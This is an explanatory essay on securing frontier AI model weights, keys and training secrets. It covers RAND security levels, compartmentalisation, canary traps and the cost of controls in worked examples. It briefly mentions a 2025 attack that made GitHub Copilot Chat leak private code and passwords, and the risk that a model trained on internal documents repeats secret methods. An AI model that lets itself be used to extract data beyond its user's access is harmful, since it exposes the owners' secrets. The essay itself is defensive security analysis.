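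The people who manage these systems still have to log in, and a password is another compact secret. Login details made up almost half of the sensitive items found in Ponemon Institute's American trials. If a password alone is enough to make the system release a key, a glimpse of that password may be as useful to a thief as the key itself. Requiring a physical security key as well prevents this, because someone who photographs the login screen still doesn't have the device.

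A key can be unsafe even if only part of it leaks. If a thief's copy of a 64-character hexadecimal key has one wrong character, there are only 960 corrections to try (64 positions with 15 alternatives each). If eight known positions are blank, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can still search. If half the characters are missing, there are about 3 × 10^38, far too many to search in practice. A developer should therefore replace a key after even a partial exposure, without trying to work out how much of it somebody remembered.

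Using several keys limits the damage from losing one. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate keys and a separate key management system for each compartment, meaning a group of people and systems with its own secrets. Separate keys can also protect weights. If every drive has its own key, a photographed key unlocks only one drive. That is still a serious loss if the drive contains a complete model, so separate keys work best when each model is split across several drives.

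The developer's options also depend on whether the drive or the key is lost first. If a drive disappears while its key is still safe, the developer can move any other data that depends on that key to a new one and destroy every copy of the old key. Nobody will then be able to open the stolen drive, even with an insider's help. If the key leaks first, the developer can re-encrypt the weights before a drive goes missing, as long as every backup is re-encrypted too. Many storage systems encrypt data with one key and then encrypt that key with another. Changing only the outer key would not stop a thief who had learned the inner one.

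Both remedies work only if the developer notices the first loss before the second occurs. Once a thief has the drive and the matching key, changing the key at the facility does not protect the stolen copy. For a training method, the developer has no such remedy, because it cannot change what a former employee remembers.

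## Choosing controls by what is to be protected

A developer should probably choose the controls for each room based on what it needs to protect there. Closing a server's USB ports can stop someone from copying a terabyte of weights, but an engineer could still remember a training method. Banning phones can stop someone from photographing that method on a screen, but photographing the weights was never a practical way to steal them.

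### The matching argument

This reasoning has three premises:

1. Every control costs money or working time, so a developer can't use all of them everywhere.
2. An asset's size determines how it can leave the building.
3. A control prevents a theft only if it blocks a route that the thief needs.

If all three are true, a developer gets the most protection for its money by matching each room's controls to the assets in it.

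Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2, the first two of their five security levels for insights, to impose little burden because they are mostly ordinary good practice, such as disk encryption. A developer can adopt these measures everywhere without matching them to particular assets. The burden becomes noticeable at ISL3, and at ISL4 and ISL5 it changes how the whole company works. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to coercion. At ISL5, they might have to live on or next to the site. Matching controls to assets is most useful for measures like these, which a company would want to impose on as few people as possible.

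A compact secret can leave by any route that could carry the weights, and by several others that the weights are too large for. Closing ports therefore helps protect both, while banning cameras helps protect only the secrets. RAND's levels have the same asymmetry, since a company can combine WSL4 with ISL2 but not ISL4 with WSL2.

Besides an asset's size, a developer should consider which people need to see it to do their jobs. A decryption key is as compact as many training methods but easier to protect, because nobody has to read it.

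The premise about blocking routes is too strict if taken literally, because an alarm can help guards stop a thief even though it doesn't block a route. Matching also identifies only which routes to cover, not how many independent layers of protection each route needs.

Even with these qualifications, the argument helps a company decide which of a level's measures to introduce first if it can't introduce them all at once. RAND leaves that decision to each company, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not rank the measures within a level.

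### One secret in several forms

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reject extending the matching argument to give each type of insight its own controls, because one insight often exists in several forms at once. If a company classifies a training recipe as "code" and closes the ports, a thief can still take the design document or get a developer to talk. A list of controls for each type would therefore be incomplete and could mislead the people relying on it. RAND instead describes a full set of measures for each class of attacker.

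This is a strong objection to distinguishing among insights, but it is much weaker against the distinction between weights and compact secrets. Every complete copy of a large model's weights is a large file. The versions of Mistral Large 4 considered so far range from a hypothetical 151 GB to a 12.6 TB training checkpoint, and a thief would need a storage device or a network connection to take any of them. Nobody can leak the weights in conversation. A developer can therefore have some confidence that its list of routes for stealing weights is complete.

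The company can also accept the objection and still treat compact secrets as a single group. If it protects the code, the document and the conversation together, it doesn't have to decide whether the recipe is code or knowledge.

RAND's work separates the two assets in the same way. The 2024 benchmark for WSL2 requires weights to stay on servers, which rules out many attacks on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation of insights extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Because weights are files in known places, the 2024 report could also examine them in five specific settings, such as training and public use. The 2026 report has no such list for insights and focuses on attack methods that could work in any setting.

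Model weights and compact secrets can overlap. An adapter for an open model consists of weights but may be small enough to treat as a compact secret. Stolen weights can also reveal secrets. Banerjee argues in a short personal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer does research. His exception is a model trained on the company's internal documents, because a thief might get it to repeat the methods described there. A reader doubted that companies include such material in their training data. RAND nevertheless addresses this risk at ISL2, where a company must review any use of sensitive research documents for training and keep the resulting models within the same security boundary.

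### Limiting who knows a secret

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights, and the experts they consulted strongly agreed.

The main example is a fictional company with a training recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr. Chen, who selects training data, works on a different team from the people who developed the recipe. She needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data.

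| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files on a secure company system | Every team's files |
| ISL2 | The other team's leader sends her a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
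| ISL3 | An authorised colleague writes a summary without the techniques, and the system logs the transfer | The same, but requests to many teams trigger an alarm |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark | The same, but a leaked copy can be traced to her |
| ISL5 | The summary travels on a storage device between isolated facilities, under the control of two people | Her own team's material and the summary, with no digital route to the other team |

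From ISL2 upwards, Dr. Chen never learns the recipe, so she can't reveal it if she changes jobs or talks freely at a party. Compartments can keep people from learning the recipe, which matters because an exit search can't detect what they remember.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know it, then:

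chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999^n

The chance of a leak is 63 percent if 1,000 people know the method and 5 percent if 50 do. The rate behind these figures is invented, and a determined attacker would concentrate on the 50, so the real benefit would be smaller. But the calculation is the same whether the method leaves in a photograph, a notebook or a conversation. Limiting who knows the method therefore works for all of these routes, including those that limits on carried objects don't stop.

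It may be possible to keep the number that low. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, that probably only dozens of people at a company need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, though more may need to know the basic idea.

For some insights, however, the basic idea is the secret. Most of the value of the Chinchilla result is in a single ratio of training text to parameters, so a summary that included the ratio would give most of that value away. Compartments therefore protect a complicated recipe better than an idea that fits into one sentence.

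Compartmentalization also makes research harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the strictest rule, which limits each person to one compartment, as particularly challenging for AI companies because researchers often have to combine insights from several areas. Someone who knows only one part of a system may miss a problem caused by how the parts interact.

An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may also suggest code from a compartment that its user isn't allowed to open. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that extracted code and passwords from private projects. RAND's ISL4 forbids assistants that send data to outside companies. An assistant on the company's own servers could still reveal code from other compartments, so it needs the same access limits as the person using it.

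Compartments cannot stop people from leaking what they legitimately know, but they can make the source easier to identify. At ISL4, a company may give different groups slightly different versions of a recipe or document, a technique called a canary trap. If a version appears outside the company, the differences point to the group that received it. This could work even against someone who carries the information out in memory, if they would remember the altered detail.

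### What each stolen asset is worth

Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can apply a stolen insight to many generations of models and adapt it to different hardware. In this respect, some insights are more strategically valuable than any single model.

By some estimates, better algorithms have made computing power about three times as effective each year, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these trends amount to about a 15-fold annual increase in effective computing power. Someone who steals every new method but has no additional hardware gets only the threefold gain.

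DeepSeek shows the value and limits of good methods. Public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests while using about a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this partly to DeepSeek's algorithmic innovations and do not present it as a case of theft. The company put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but analysts estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A thief with the same methods and only a few million dollars could not have repeated DeepSeek's work.

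Some insights require less hardware. Techniques for improving a finished model often cost little to apply, so a small team could use a stolen one on an open-weight model that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that such insights might deserve particular attention because they could help individuals or small groups increase a public model's dangerous capabilities.

Weights, like insights, lose value over time, as similar models become freely available. Banerjee argues that if open models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones, a stolen closed model adds little. He considers an unreleased model much more valuable if it can speed up AI research. In his hypothetical example, a country that is behind steals a model that makes AI research five times faster and uses it to catch up.

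Someone with little hardware who wants to misuse a powerful model next week would prefer to steal the weights. A state with large data centres and skilled researchers might gain more from stealing a new training method, especially if a stolen model would soon be out of date.

### Which asset to protect first

A 2024 RAND report focused on model weights because a thief can use them immediately and because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which many more people need to know. Training data are also harder to control than weights, since they often come from public sources or commercial suppliers. The report still called the confidentiality of other assets crucial to security.

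In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gave priority to algorithmic secrets because they needed strong protection sooner than weights did. He expected the most dangerous theft of weights to involve a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Stealing GPT-4's weights would do comparatively little damage. But AI companies were already developing the methods for AGI, years before its weights would exist. He didn't recommend delaying work on protecting weights, because he thought the necessary hardware and data centres would take years to prepare.

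He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He based this partly on algorithms improving about threefold a year, a rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite. But they note that newer insights may replace a stolen one. They also note that it is highly contested whether society benefits more from sharing broadly useful insights or from controlling them, a question that his estimate of their value to a rival doesn't answer.

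Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, but such a leak might never become public, so it is hard to tell whether he was right. The argument about timing also weakens as models improve. By his own reasoning, weights become an urgent target once a model can do AI research, because a thief could then use the model to develop new methods.

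As evidence that companies can keep compact secrets, he pointed to quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade. People had told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to destroy such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This evidence is encouraging but second-hand. A trading firm can also profit from a method without offering it to the public, whereas an AI company's customers can study its products and may be able to infer how they work.

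Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is less optimistic about protecting secrets. He wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* soon after the company released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In the essay, he expects protecting a large fraction of algorithmic secrets to be too expensive, because people can remember them, pass them on in a sentence or two, and take them to a new employer. He thinks some are worth protecting for a time, but that weights are more realistic to protect through a large joint effort by companies and governments.

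He compares weights to the private keys that secure communication on the internet. Billions of people rely on those keys, but hardly anyone needs direct access to them. To illustrate how size protects weights, he claims that writing down a trillion parameters at one per second would take hundreds of thousands of years. It would take about 32,000, but the error doesn't affect his argument. He also acknowledges that protecting weights is far from easy, and that the confidential computing then available did not work at the scale of the largest models.

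### How much security slows research

Brundage and Aschenbrenner disagree less about what is valuable than about how much protection costs. Situational Awareness compares a country whose companies work at 90 percent speed and keep their secrets with one whose companies work at full speed and lose everything. The slower country is clearly better off. Most real choices fall between these extremes, and a simple formula shows how the answer changes:

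advantage = speed of progress × share of secrets that remain secret

Suppose a company would keep half its secrets without additional security. Its advantage is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the new measures slow its work by 10 percent, it has to keep about 56 percent of its secrets to break even, since 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5. If they slow its work by 50 percent, it has to keep every secret to break even. The formula leaves out rivals' own discoveries and the harm a thief could do with a stolen method.

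Brundage uses 50 percent as an example of a slowdown that no company could accept. He says most individual measures would slow work far less, but introducing them all at once would be very disruptive. He thought the leading company was at most a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so even a moderate delay could end its lead. Researchers might also leave for a less restrictive employer and take with them some of the secrets the measures were meant to protect.

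Aschenbrenner recognised that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt a single company competing with others, but argued that none would fall behind if all of them accepted it. He also expected the government to impose strict security eventually, and argued that starting gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden change. Brundage hopes to reduce the burden through shared research and publicly documented designs that many companies could use.

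The 10 and 50 percent figures are illustrations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't give a figure for the slowdown, but they describe how their experts disagreed about it. Experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they differed on whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular organisation.

The experts' views on expensive physical measures differed by profession. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing, shielding against electronic signals and specially built secure facilities were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Each group may have been judging from the attacks it knew best. A company mainly worried about criminals and disgruntled employees therefore has less reason to pay for shielded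 rooms than one that expects a foreign intelligence service to target it.

Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, while most specialised in security. The group was therefore well qualified to judge how attacks work, but less so to judge how much a restriction would slow down a research team. A company could measure the slowdown by testing a restriction with one team before extending it to everyone.

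### A worked example with two rooms

A hypothetical company has one compute hall and one research office. Ten people may enter the hall, where the servers hold 1.05 TB of weights and run the training code. Two hundred people work in the office on company laptops, which they take home in the evening. Approved software lets them use the model without reading its weights. The company's most valuable compact secret is a training recipe that 30 of the office staff need to know.

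The company is considering closed ports, encryption at rest, a device ban, exit screening and compartments. It is worried about five kinds of theft, and the table lists the rooms in which each control would normally stop each kind. "Removing a drive" means taking a server's drive from the hall or a laptop from the office.

| Control | Copying weights to a memory card | Removing a drive | Copying code to a memory card | Photographing a screen | Remembering a method |
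|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed ports | Both rooms | Neither | Both rooms | Neither | Neither |
| Encryption at rest | Neither | Hall | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Device ban | Both, if guards find the card | Neither | Both, if guards find the card | Both rooms | Neither |
| Exit screening | Neither reliably | Hall | Neither reliably | Neither reliably | Neither |
| Compartments | Neither | Smaller loss in the office | Smaller loss in the office | Smaller loss in the office | Smaller loss in the office |

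In the hall, closed ports and encryption come first because together they cover both ways of taking the weights and require little staff time. Exit screening is a sensible third control because guards have a good chance of finding a server drive.

A device ban in the hall is a second layer of protection for the weights in case someone reopens a port. It also prevents people from photographing the training code. If each of the ten people spends five minutes a day leaving and collecting a phone, the ban takes 50 minutes a day in total.

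Compartments give less protection in the hall because the servers need every part of the training code to run it, so an administrator there may be able to see the secrets of several teams. RAND's ISL3 includes a partial remedy, in which the system assembles the sensitive parts only when a job needs them and removes or locks the result afterwards. This leaves the administrator less time to copy the code, but someone who controls the system while the job is running may still be able to read it.

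The order is different in the office. Closed ports still help because they stop researchers from copying code onto a card and provide a second layer of protection for the weights if someone moves them there by mistake. Encryption protects the data on a laptop that a stranger steals, but neither encryption nor exit screening stops employees from misusing the laptops they take home every evening.

That leaves photographs and memory. A device ban for all 200 people would take almost 17 hours of working time a day, although only 30 of them know the recipe. If the company moves those 30 into a separate room and bans devices only there, the ban would take two and a half hours a day.

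This works only if the recipe stays in that room. If its users can open it on their laptops at home, they can photograph it there, and if they discuss it in an ordinary meeting room, someone else's phone may record it. The company should therefore set up the compartment before the ban, by deciding who needs the recipe and removing everyone else's access to it. It also has to stop the 30 from opening the recipe outside the room, which will probably inconvenience them more than locking away their phones.

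Exit screening for the separate room is the least urgent control. With phones banned and ports closed, guards would mostly be looking for paper and hidden devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require such screening at ISL4, so the company should add it if leading state-sponsored attackers are expected. If the main worry is an employee taking files to a competitor, the money may be better spent on monitoring access to the recipe.

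Even with all five controls in place, an administrator might reopen a port. Requiring two people to approve sensitive changes would reduce that risk. One person might take a drive while another supplies the key, which would be less likely if separate teams kept the drives and the keys. The company also has to reassess the office whenever someone wants to use a smaller model there, because that model's weights might fit on a laptop.

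The largest remaining risk is that any of the 30 people who know the recipe could describe it to a new employer. The company can limit what each one learns, have them sign a confidentiality agreement, and explain their obligations when they leave. RAND treats confidentiality agreements only as a supplement to technical controls. The company can also use the time before the recipe leaks to develop a better one.

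The device ban takes up two and a half hours a day whether or not the recipe is still secret. If a rival publishes the same method, the company should end the ban or move it to a room with a newer secret.
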